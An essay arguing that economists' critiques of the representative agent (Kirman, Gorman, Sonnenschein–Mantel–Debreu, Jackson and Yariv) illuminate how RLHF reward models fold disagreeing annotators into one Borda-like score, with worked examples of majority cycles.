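# The representative agent in economics as a precedent for single-principal AI alignment

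## The representative agent, the single principal and the comparison between them

In economics, a representative agent is an imagined optimizing individual whose choices stand in for the combined choices of a population. Macroeconomists began using it in the 1970s and relied on it heavily from the 1980s. Their models represented a country's millions of households, which differ in income and tastes, as one household whose spending was the country's total spending. Critics objected that groups do not generally behave like individuals, and that a model with one person in it cannot show who gains, who loses or how people fail to coordinate.

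AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, often relies on a similar simplification. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system should act. Single-principal alignment models the principal as one agent with one set of preferences, even when the system will serve millions of people who disagree. Economists' experience with the representative agent may show what this simplification hides and when it does no harm.

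The word "principal" comes from economics, where a principal (a company's shareholders, say) delegates work to an agent (its manager) whose aims and information differ from the principal's. LaCroix (2026) applies this framework to AI and traces misalignment to how people specify objectives, who holds which information, and whose interests count. The word "agent" can mislead here, because the AI system is the agent in this framework, while the economists' representative agent corresponds to the principal, the party whose preferences the system should serve.

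### One household for a whole economy

James Hartley, an economist who has written the history of the idea, sets out the procedure in his encyclopedia entry *Representative Agent*. It begins with one person, who enjoys goods and leisure but must work to obtain goods. Suppose this person works for a share n of the available time and produces c = A·n, where A is productivity. If satisfaction equals log c + ψ·log(1 − n), where ψ is the weight on leisure, the best choice is n = 1/(1 + ψ), which gives consumption of c = A/(1 + ψ). If productivity rises by 5%, this person consumes 5% more and works the same hours.

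So far, the formula describes one person. The economist then treats it as an exact description of the nation and predicts that national consumption will rise by 5%. The calculation omits the distribution of income. A tax that transfers money from poor households to rich ones changes nothing in this model, because the single household both pays the tax and receives the money. Economists build heterogeneous-agent models to account for differences between people in income, wealth, tastes or risk.

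Economists use the term "representative agent" in different senses. Some models assume that everybody is identical. Others allow people to differ but assume that their choices add up to what one maximizing individual would choose, which is true only under strict mathematical conditions. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, use a still more demanding definition, in which the agent inherits the structure of the population's preferences.

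### From Edgeworth to Lucas

The idea of a representative agent is older than macroeconomics. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Francis Edgeworth (1881) defended William Stanley Jevons's theory of exchange, which describes two dealers swapping goods at a definite rate. Edgeworth had shown that two isolated people have no such rate, because many bargains would suit them both and nothing in the theory picks one out. Jevons's dealers therefore had to be a "typical couple", each a "representative particular" with a class of competitors in the background whose rivalry fixed the price. An individual could represent the class because the theory still included the competitors. Edgeworth also kept two such individuals, who traded with each other, whereas most of the later macroeconomic models have one.

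Alfred Marshall then introduced a representative firm to describe the supply curve of an industry whose firms differ. Hartley's entry dates this to Marshall's *Principles of Economics* of 1890, but the date is doubtful. Lionel Robbins, who attacked the idea in his 1928 essay *The Representative Firm*, could not find it in the first edition, and *The Paradoxical Fate of the Representative Firm* (2009) gives 1891. Hartley recounts in *Retrospectives* (1996) that critics drove the idea out of economics, objecting that it could not account for economic growth and ignored important differences between firms. He thinks the same criticisms apply to the modern representative agent.

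Mid-twentieth-century economists modelled the economy without a single representative agent. According to *Agents and Markets*, a research project of the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), earlier theories of general equilibrium (how all markets fit together) used optimization to explain individuals, but explained the behaviour of markets with a separate account in which nobody optimized. In the recent literature, the equilibrium of the whole economy is the rational action of one agent.

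An argument about policy helped to bring this about. The large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s had roughly the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy and other outside forces, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that economists estimated from past data. To judge a new policy, they put a new x into the equation, kept θ as it was and ran the model forward. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ is a summary of people's decision rules, and that people choose those rules in the light of the policy they expect. A new policy changes θ. The old estimate then gives the wrong answer, however well it fitted the past. This is the Lucas critique.

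One of his examples is a temporary income tax surcharge. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and normally spends 90. A surcharge of 10 leaves it with 90, and at the old ratio, it would now spend 81. But a household that knows the surcharge will lapse next year is hardly poorer over its lifetime, and might cut its spending only to 88. It would then be spending almost 98% of its disposable income instead of 90%, and the forecast would fail immediately. Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well over short periods, but he argued that this success was no evidence about their answers to policy questions.

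The remedy was to build models from the decision problems that people face, which economists call microfoundations, so that an economist could recalculate people's behaviour under each new policy. The argument does not require modelling only one person. Lucas's own example of aggregate supply adds up suppliers in separate markets, each of whom sees a different local price. But no one could model the decisions of every household in a country, so a single household was the obvious shortcut. Hartley remarks in his encyclopedia entry that nobody ever wrote an explicit defence of it. Economists also preferred a single household because they wanted their model economies to have one stable equilibrium, so that they could compare the economy before and after a policy. They could guarantee such an equilibrium by modelling one textbook individual, but not by modelling many.

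### Kirman's objections

The best-known attack came from the economist Alan Kirman. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, makes four objections:

1. There is no plausible formal justification for assuming that a group of maximizing individuals itself acts like a maximizing individual.
2. Even if the stand-in's choices match those of the group today, its response to a change of policy may differ from theirs.
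3. Even if the choices match both before and after the change, the stand-in may prefer one situation while every person it represents prefers the other.
4. When data contradict the model, economists cannot tell whether they have refuted a theory of behaviour or only the assumption that there is one person.

Each of the first three objections grants what the one before it denied, so a defender who finds a population that does behave like one person must still answer the objections about policy and welfare. The objection about testing is different, and Kirman illustrates it with a puzzle about consumption. National spending seemed to react less to changes in income than a leading theory predicted for a single household, and economists devised elaborate accounts of how that household might perceive its income. Kirman points to a model by Richard Clarida in which everyone behaves as the theory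 predicts and people differ only in age. Their combined spending shows the same smooth pattern as the data.

Kirman separately objects that representative-agent models leave out coordination. In a coordination failure, all parties would gain by leaving an outcome together, but none can leave it alone. Kirman holds that economists should view unemployment this way. In a model with one decision-maker, there is nobody to coordinate with and often no trade. He sets this objection apart from his four numbered ones because economists can easily answer that they built the models for other questions. The four numbered objections are meant to hold even on the questions the models were built for.

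Kirman also considers the usual defence, that the single household is a convenient fiction for the economy's basic path and real trading is just movement around it. This defence requires an economy knocked off the path to return to it, which theory does not guarantee in general. He concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". Economists kept using it, and its forecasting record turned out to be more mixed than his verdict suggests.

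### How RLHF fits one score to many people

The closest technical counterpart in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people judge favourably. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as the foundational technique of current alignment, used at all the leading labs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues set out the standard procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) does so for readers in economics.

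It starts from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The model is capable, but its responses reflect patterns in that text rather than anyone's purpose. Developers then collect comparisons. An annotator, a person whose judgments of AI outputs serve as training data, sees a prompt x with two responses and marks the better one. Each comparison becomes a row of data containing the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

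Next comes the statistical fit. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is a reward model, a learned function that gives any AI response one score, even if no annotator saw it.

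In the last step, the developers adjust the language model, which they now call the policy, so that its responses earn high scores. A penalty keeps it close to the original model so that it does not start producing strange text that happens to score well. In the idealized case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k·r), where r is the response's score and k sets how strongly the training favors high scores.

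Fitting the reward function to annotators' choices introduces the single principal. Halpern and colleagues allow every annotator to have a private reward function, but the formula has only one r, and neither the formula nor the data used in the fit identifies who made each choice. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose response A over response B, and these are the only two responses compared. The fit gives A a lead of about 0.85. It would give the same lead if all 100 annotators were alike and each picked A seven times in ten, so it represents a group firmly split 70 to 30 as one person with a mild preference for A.

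The final step can then magnify that preference. If the original model produced A and B equally often, a push of k = 1 reproduces the 70–30 split in the trained model's answers. At k = 5, the trained model gives A about 69 times for every B.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), one alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also assumes that the comparisons reflect a single set of preferences. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses to a user's request, and have a scorer select one. They could use different scorers for different users, but the method doesn't require this.

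### Three versions of the assumption

People who object to "one principal" in alignment can mean quite different things, and the economists' critique bears on them unequally.

The most exact version of the single principal is one reward model fitted to many annotators. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the term "Value Monism" for the underlying assumption that a universal set of human preferences exists and that a single reward model can capture it. Halpern and colleagues describe the same belief in statistical terms, as the assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a common truth. They add that this assumption has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

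How troubling the assumption is depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a text is harmful, and annotators who have authority because they represent the public. If they extend the designers' judgment, there is one principal, the developer, and an annotator who dissents has made a mistake. If they provide evidence about a fact, averaging their answers may bring the result closer to the truth. Kirman's objections apply most directly when annotators represent a public that disagrees, because that is the only case in which the single score replaces many parties with claims of their own.

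In a second version, one operator gives the instructions, either a user or a company that has deployed the system. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes single-principal alignment, which concerns one person's preferences, from multi-principal alignment, which has to combine the preferences of many. By that distinction, a reward model fitted to a crowd has many principals but represents them as one. When the operator is a single person, no preferences have been merged. The problem here is that the system also affects people who give it no instructions, and their preferences are left out. A company is itself a group, so "what the operator wants" may already be an unexamined stand-in for the preferences of its members.

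The loosest version takes "human values" as a single target. It involves no data or fitting, and is often just a way of speaking. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that too much discussion of alignment assumes a single dimension of agreement with human values and ignores deep and persistent disagreement. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, object to work that treats "humanity as a monolith". Their alternative measure, in its basic form, is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population hold incompatible goals. The score is about one half for a population split evenly between two opposed goals and zero for one that shares a single goal, so treating humanity as a monolith means assuming a score of zero without measuring it. Written principles do not remove the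 problem either. Halpern and colleagues note that the "constitution" in Constitutional AI, a method that uses such principles to steer training, is itself produced by combining people's preferences.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Few alignment papers explicitly use the economists' idea. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) come closest in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They write that RLHF fits one reward model to people with different utility functions, "effectively constructing a utility function" for a "mythical" representative user, and they ask whether optimizing for that user serves real users badly on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes RLHF as designed for "a single representative user", but reaches a more favourable result about average usefulness. Both papers use distortion, a measure from social choice theory, the mathematical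 study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Their tools come from the analysis of voting rules, with little from macroeconomics. Even *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which holds that RLHF turns alignment into an economics problem, uses social choice theory to address whose preferences the trained model serves.

The term also appears in theoretical work on what kinds of preferences a rational system must have, which asks whether a financial market has a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* restates and then revises the argument that traders who each maximize utility can form a market that nobody can exploit but that has no utility function, because its implied preferences depend on the path it has taken. Along that path, wealth shifts between traders and changes their weight in the market. The argument treats markets as an example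 of agency and does not involve annotators or a reward model.

The published comparison therefore consists of an apt phrase, a body of theorems about average utility and a side discussion of markets. None of these works contains an objection-by-objection account of what Kirman's critique would lead us to expect of an AI system. That part of the comparison is new here, and because it is an argument by analogy, each step needs separate evidence. The two cases also differ in how the stand-in is chosen and used. Macroeconomists specified a household and used it mainly to describe an economy, so a bad choice of household gave them a bad forecast. AI developers estimate their stand-in from people's recorded choices and then train a system to satisfy it.

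## When many consumers can be treated as one

Kirman's first objection is that a group of maximizing individuals does not in general act like a single maximizing individual. This rests on theorems that economists proved between the 1950s and the 1980s. In the same work, they identified the special populations that do behave like a single consumer.

### Gorman's condition

An Engel curve shows how much of a good a household buys at each level of income when prices stay the same. In 1953 William Gorman worked out when a population's total demand depends only on its total income, no matter who holds that income. Every household's Engel curves must be straight lines, and for any given good, all the lines must have the same slope. If household i has income wᵢ and faces prices p, its demand for a good has the form

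xᵢ = αᵢ(p) + β(p)·wᵢ.

The first term can differ between households, so one may buy far more bread than another with the same income. The slope β has no subscript because everyone must spend an extra unit of income in the same way. Adding up the households gives

Σxᵢ = Σαᵢ(p) + β(p)·Σwᵢ,

where individual incomes appear only as a total. If a government takes 10 from one household and gives it to another, the first buys 10β less of the good, the second buys 10β more, and total demand stays the same. Now suppose that a poor household spends 40% of any extra income on food and a rich one spends 10%. Moving 10 from the rich household to the poor one raises total spending on food by 3, and no formula that contains only total income can predict this.

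*Aggregate Demand* (Oyama, 2025) shows that two familiar kinds of preferences meet Gorman's condition. Under quasi-linear preferences, a household's purchases of every good except one depend only on prices, and all extra income goes to the remaining good. Under homothetic preferences, a household with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. Homothetic preferences meet the condition if every household has the same tastes. Neither case closely matches real households, which spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Empirical studies have consistently found that Gorman's condition fails.

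*Beyond the Mean* (2024) distinguishes a "positive" representative consumer, whose choices reproduce total demand, from a "normative" one, whose gains and losses also track the population's welfare. When Gorman's condition holds, the representative consumer is both, whatever the distribution of income. A positive representative consumer can exist under much weaker conditions.

### Different tastes with fixed incomes

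Gorman wanted one representative consumer who would remain valid however people divided the income among themselves. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, write that this representative "almost never exists", and they study what happens without the requirement. If every household has homothetic preferences, which may now differ, and each keeps a fixed share of total income, some single consumer always reproduces total demand. Edmund Eisenberg proved this in 1961. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev give a simple recipe for finding the consumer. Let Eₖ(p) be the least that household k must spend at prices p to reach a fixed level of satisfaction, and let sₖ be its share of total income. The combined consumer's spending function E satisfies

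ln E(p) = Σ sₖ·ln Eₖ(p).

In one of their examples, one person buys only bread and has a third of the income, and another buys only wine and has the rest. Whatever the prices, the pair spends a third of its money on bread and two thirds on wine. A single consumer with Cobb–Douglas preferences, who always divides spending in fixed proportions, would do the same. But this consumer wants some of each good, while each real person wants only one. If income moves from one person to the other, the proportions change, and a consumer with different preferences is needed to represent the pair.

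So a representative consumer can exist without resembling anyone in the population. Whether it resembles them depends on the type of preferences they have. Cobb–Douglas consumers who divide their spending in different proportions can be represented by another Cobb–Douglas consumer, but the representative of people who each want a single good is not someone who wants a single good.

Fixed income shares are also a strong assumption. A wheat farmer gets richer when the price of wheat rises, so a change in prices usually redistributes income. A family or government could offset this with transfers, but nothing in an ordinary market does so.

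### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

If a consistent person picks one basket of goods when they could afford another, they will not pick the second when they can afford the first. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Groups can violate it even if every member obeys it.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 12 to spend. Ann always buys six apples first and spends the rest on bread. Ben always buys six loaves first and spends the rest on apples. When apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, Ann buys six apples and no bread, and Ben buys six loaves and three apples. Together they buy nine apples and six loaves. When apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, they buy six apples and nine loaves. The pair therefore buys more apples when apples are more expensive. At either set of prices, they could have bought the other basket for 21 and had 3 left over. Ann and Ben each have stable preferences,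 but a single person who shopped as the pair does would seem to have none.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows how far this can go. It concerns an economy where people own goods and trade them. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want to consume minus the amount they own, and the economy is in equilibrium when total excess demand is zero for every good. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, investigated which properties of individual excess demand remain after adding people together. By 1974 he, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu had established that only three do:

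- Continuity, which means that demand does not jump when prices change slightly.
- Walras's law, which means that total excess demand has a value of zero at current prices, because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth.
- Homogeneity, which means that only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

In Debreu's version, if we set aside prices very close to zero, any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some population of textbook consumers. The population needs only as many consumers as there are goods.

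To see why this worried economists, take an economy with bread and wine, and let r be the price of wine in loaves. Suppose that the excess demand for wine is

z(r) = −(r − 1)(r − 2)(r − 3).

Walras's law then fixes the excess demand for bread, and the theorem guarantees that some population of well-behaved consumers produces this pattern over any range that excludes prices near the extremes. The economy has three equilibria, at r = 1, 2 and 3. If the price rises whenever buyers want more wine than there is, it moves towards 1 from any point below 2 and towards 3 from any point above 2, so the middle equilibrium is unstable. With three or more goods, prices may never settle.

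Kirman argues that macroeconomists who modelled one household obtained their single, stable equilibrium by assumption, because no conditions on individuals taken separately could guarantee it. He considers the partial defence that equilibria are usually isolated from one another, so an economy at a stable equilibrium might move to the nearest new one after a small change. He thinks this argument is full of pitfalls, and it offers little help with large policy changes.

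Prices redistribute income, as in the wheat farmer example, but removing this effect leaves most of the problem in place. In *Aggregation and Market Demand*, Chiappori and Ekeland (1999) gave people incomes in money and fixed the distribution in advance. They showed that, near any given set of prices, any sufficiently smooth function that respects the total budget can still be the total demand of some population with at least as many people as goods. The result is local because nobody can consume a negative amount, which rules out some patterns over the full range of prices.

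These theorems show that individual rationality does not rule out a disorderly economy, but they do not show that real economies are disorderly. The proofs can also involve people with odd preferences. In Debreu's construction, each person wants to buy more of one particular good regardless of the prices of the others.

### Nearly identical people

Any excess demand function with the three properties above can arise even when consumers closely resemble one another. Kirman and Koch (1986), in *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*, showed this for an economy in which everyone has the same tastes and owns goods in the same proportions, so that a person with twice the wealth of another stays twice as wealthy whatever happens to prices. The result holds for any distribution of wealth except a perfectly equal one, so the differences in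 wealth can be as small as one likes.

The disorder comes from how people with the same tastes change their spending as they get richer. Two people with slightly different incomes may respond differently to a price change, and with suitably chosen tastes, those differences can add up to any pattern of total demand. A single imagined consumer with the population's tastes and total income would generally make different choices from the population.

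However, Kirman and Koch pick the incomes first and then construct tastes to suit them. If tastes are fixed first and incomes then move closer together, total demand approaches an average person's demand multiplied by the population. Their theorem therefore shows that similarity alone does not guarantee this result. A modeller also has to know how sharply people's choices respond to the remaining differences.

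If everyone has identical homothetic preferences, this particular problem disappears, because people then divide their spending among goods in the same proportions whatever their income. But Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, found that an economy can have several equilibria if the preferences are only nearly identical.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorems

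Macroeconomists usually assume a representative agent rather than derive one from a population's demand. They write down a utility function V(x; a), where x is an outcome and a is a characteristic such as patience or caution, and pick one value of a to stand for everyone. Jackson and Yariv ask when this is legitimate. They give each person a weight λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and require the representative's utility to equal the weighted average of the population's utilities.

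With private goods, each person receives their own allocation xᵢ and the representative receives the average, so the requirement is

Σλᵢ·V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σλᵢ·xᵢ; ā),

where ā is the representative's characteristic. Jackson and Yariv prove that this can hold for all allocations only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a). An extra unit must be worth the same amount, c, to everyone, however much they already have. The reason is that goods can move between people without changing the average. The right-hand side then stays the same, so the left-hand side must too, and this is possible only if the recipients gain exactly what the others lose. People with such preferences would not mind risk at all and would value their last unit of consumption as highly as their first. Economic models almost never assume this.

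With common goods, such as a public park, everybody receives the same x. The requirement becomes Σλᵢ·V(x; aᵢ) = V(x; ā), and it can hold for every mix of characteristics only if

V(x; a) = h(a)·f(x) + g(x).

This condition is less strict because people can disagree, but only about how much weight to give one shared consideration, f, relative to another, g. Suppose residents agree on how pleasant each park design would be and how much it would cost, and differ only in how much they care about pleasantness relative to cost. One resident with an intermediate attitude can then represent them.

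Attitudes to risk do not fit this form. A standard utility function for a reward x is

V(x; a) = (x^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a),

where a is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a measure of how much a person dislikes gambling with a given fraction of x. Each person's coefficient is the same at every level of x. The group's coefficient is

Σλᵢ·aᵢ·x^(−aᵢ) / Σλᵢ·x^(−aᵢ),

which is an average of the individual coefficients with weights that depend on x. Suppose that two people share a reward, count equally, and have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. At x = 0.01, the factor x^(−a) is about 2.5 for the bolder person and 39.8 for the more cautious one, so caution dominates and the group's coefficient is about 0.76. At x = 1 the factors are equal and the coefficient is 0.5. At x = 100 it is about 0.24, because the bolder person now dominates. No single constant describes the pair. A researcher who averaged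 the two coefficients would get 0.5, which is correct only at x = 1.

Jackson and Yariv had earlier found the same problem with patience. Suppose that one person values money a year away at 90% of money now, another values it at 50%, and their valuations count equally. The pair must choose between 100 in ten years and 120 in eleven. Today, the impatient person hardly cares about either amount, so the patient person's view prevails and the pair plans to wait for the 120. When the tenth year arrives, the 100 is worth 100 to each of them, while the 120 is worth 108 to the patient person and only 60 to the impatient one. The pair now takes the 100, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

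These results are narrower than the title *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* suggests. With common goods, a weighted average of utilities is also a utility function, and at any one date it ranks all the options consistently. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that an average of concave functions (those with diminishing returns) is also concave, so a representative agent exists within that very broad class, though not within the narrow family of functions that describes each member. A modeller who decided how much each person should count could represent the group with a flexible enough function.

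### Order from dispersion

Differences between people can also make total demand more regular than individual demand. Hildenbrand (1983), in *On the "Law of Demand"*, assumed that everyone has the same demand function, that it satisfies the weak axiom, and that each higher band of income contains fewer people than the one below. He proved that the market then obeys the law of demand, meaning that people in total buy less of a good when its price rises and nothing else changes. Individuals need not obey this law. A poor household might buy more of a staple food when its price rises, because it can no longer afford better food.

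The argument is short if we consider a single good. A price rise affects a person's demand f in two ways. It encourages the person to switch to other goods, which never increases f, and it makes the person poorer, which changes demand by −f·(df/dw), where w is income. Only the second effect can cause trouble, and it does so when people buy less of the good as they get richer. But f·(df/dw) is half the rate at which f² changes with income. If ρ(w) is the share of people at each income, integration by parts gives its average across the population as

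−½ ∫ f²·ρ′(w) dw.

Since f² is never negative and ρ falls as income rises, this average cannot be negative. Some people may buy more when the price goes up, but the others cut back by more.

Kirman and Koch also assumed identical tastes and reached the opposite conclusion. Hildenbrand avoids that conclusion by assuming a continuous spread of incomes with a particular shape. Real income distributions don't have that shape, since they rise before they fall. Kirman calls the result an important step but considers the assumption unacceptable. Härdle, Hildenbrand and Jerison (1991), in *Empirical Evidence on the Law of Demand*, instead estimated the average income effects from British data on family spending. The estimates satisfied a condition sufficient for the law of demand, although the method relies on an assumption about how household characteristics vary with income.

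In *Transformations of the commodity space, behavioral heterogeneity, and the aggregation problem*, Grandmont (1992) modelled differences in tastes by starting with one demand function and rescaling the quantities of each good to produce many different consumers, roughly as if a litre of milk went twice as far in one household as in another. If the scaling factors are spread widely and evenly enough, the share of total spending on each good hardly changes with prices. The market then behaves almost like a single Cobb–Douglas consumer, with a unique and stable equilibrium.

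Giraud and Quah show in *Heterotic Models of Aggregate Demand* that, for consumers with equal incomes, the change in a good's average spending share is at most B times the largest change in the logarithm of any price, where B measures how steeply the distribution of scaling factors rises and falls. Stretching the distribution to ten times its width cuts B to a tenth. The proof does not require anyone to maximize utility. Kirman points out that people only have to stay within their budgets, which he regards as highly damaging to economists who want to derive orderly demand from individual rationality.

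Economists have disputed whether diversity produces the order. Kurt Hildenbrand (1998), in *On J.M. Grandmont's Modelling of Behavioral Heterogeneity*, objected that widely spread scaling factors need not mean widely different behaviour. If a consumer's spending shares level off at extreme prices, a wide spread puts most people in the flat region, where each spends fixed shares, so market demand is orderly because nearly every individual's demand already is. Quah, in *Demand Is Heterogenous in Grandmont's Model*, replied that the order can also arise because some people raise their spending share after a price change while others cut it, and these changes cancel out. Giraud and Quah show that both can happen, depending on the demand function one starts with. If spending shares keep varying however extreme prices become, the order must come from cancellation. Critics find such behaviour implausible,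 but Giraud and Quah answer that a model only has to be realistic over the range of prices and incomes it is meant to describe.

### The prediction for alignment

Annotators who compare AI responses face no prices or budgets, so most of these theorems do not apply to them directly. The closest match is Jackson and Yariv's result for common goods, because a single trained model serves many people at once. If people agree on how useful and how harmful each response is, and differ only in the weight they give to harm, an intermediate weight represents the average of their utilities exactly. There may be no such weight if they disagree about what counts as harmful.

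Economic theory therefore implies that a population's judgments need not have the structure of one person's preferences, even if its members are very similar. Three annotators, each with a consistent ranking, can produce a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Recruiting annotators with similar backgrounds makes a single reward function safer only if their remaining differences have little effect on their judgments, which developers would have to measure.

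In Grandmont's dispersion model, total demand looks as if it came from one sensible consumer, even though the people behind it have different tastes and may not be maximizing anything. By analogy, a single reward model could fit pooled judgments well even if the annotators disagree, so a good fit would not show that they share the preferences it represents. To check whether they do, developers would need to know which annotator made which judgment.

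## What a single reward model computes from people who disagree

A single reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons ranks the responses even when the annotators disagree. Under ideal conditions, the ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Social choice theorists' results about this rule therefore describe the imagined person whom the reward model represents.

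### How the fit becomes a vote

A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. Halpern and colleagues show why a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by this score. They take an idealized case with one prompt and unlimited comparisons, in which training can set the score of each response freely. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) be the logistic function. Training looks for the scores r that minimize

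L(r) = −E[P(y, z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E is the average over pairs of responses that developers draw at random from one pool. If the score of a single response y changes slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] − E[P(y, z)],

where the averages now run over y's opponents z. At the minimum, this rate is zero for every response, so the two averages are equal. The second is y's Borda score. The first is the share of comparisons that the fitted model predicts y will win, and it rises with r(y), because a higher score improves y's chances against every opponent. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

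In 1929, Ernst Zermelo found that the two averages are equal while working out how to score tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to RLHF.

The fit matches each response's overall win rate, but it can predict the wrong winner between two responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with five annotators and three responses. Two annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and three rank them C, A, B. Response C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none, so A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six. The fit therefore gives A the highest score, about 0.31 above C. These scores imply that 58% of people would choose A over C, but only 40% do.

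The equivalence depends on letting each response have its own score. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared parameters, so their rankings can differ from Borda's. They can even rank a response below one that everyone likes less. Some developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Copeland would put C first in the example.

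### What the rule rewards

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. The five annotators illustrate this, since none of them ranks A last, while three rank C first and two rank it last. The rule lowers the rank of responses that divide people, and critics have long complained that it helps bland options at the expense of distinctive ones.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the statistical form of the training loss, and not only developers' safety tuning, can make chatbots feel like "the safe average." The Borda result makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the blandness comes from the loss.

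The rule also gives too little weight to strong feelings. It effectively replaces a person's utility for a response with the share of alternatives that the person likes less. Once a response beats nearly all the alternatives, making it far more valuable to that person hardly changes its score. In an example from *Distributional Preference Learning*, a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons underweights the needs of a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, the US government's grants for such students.

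### Majority cycles

A Condorcet cycle can make the annotators' disagreement vanish from the scores altogether. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses as follows:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second group prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third group prefers C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same two-to-one margin, so all three have a Borda score of one half and receive the same fitted reward. A population indifferent among the three responses would produce the same scores. Because training changes the language model only where rewards differ, the model would keep giving these responses as often as it did before training.

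No other scores would fit better. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a win rate of two thirds requires a gap of log 2, or about 0.69, between two scores. The gaps from A to B to C and back to A would have to add up to 2.08, but with fixed scores they always add up to zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no majority cycle. The Bradley–Terry model has a stricter condition. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the model describes the pooled data exactly only if each response y has a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating z are h(y)/h(z). For example, if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, then A must beat C by four to one. The five annotators above have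 no majority cycle, but they violate this condition.

Developers can also make the condition hold by design. Suppose one text generator produces all the winning responses and another produces all the losing ones. The condition then holds if h(y) is the probability of y under the first generator divided by its probability under the second. The Bradley–Terry model can fit such data perfectly because of how developers made the pairs, so a perfect fit would not be evidence about whether people agree.

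Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among those rankings produce a cycle. The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. If three annotators each pick a ranking completely at random, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 12/216, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. For 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. Liu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, the probability approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator has a strict ranking, drawn independently of the others, and that some responses may be more popular than others only within fixed limits.

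This theorem is about adding responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about growing pools of annotators. Under its assumptions, adding annotators can make cycles rarer. All annotators draw their rankings from the same distribution, so if some responses are more popular than others, a large enough pool will prefer the more popular response in every pair, leaving no cycles. Many of the theorem's cycles therefore arise by chance in small panels, unlike the lasting conflict between the three groups above. Independent random rankings also poorly describe annotators who can all see that one response is wrong. Cycles seem to be rare in real elections, and the theorem does not measure how common they are in real feedback.

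### Finer distinctions expose more disagreement

A typical reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the score from that. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore receive the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts the pooled choices than the best possible predictor would, is the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises because no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates that remain.

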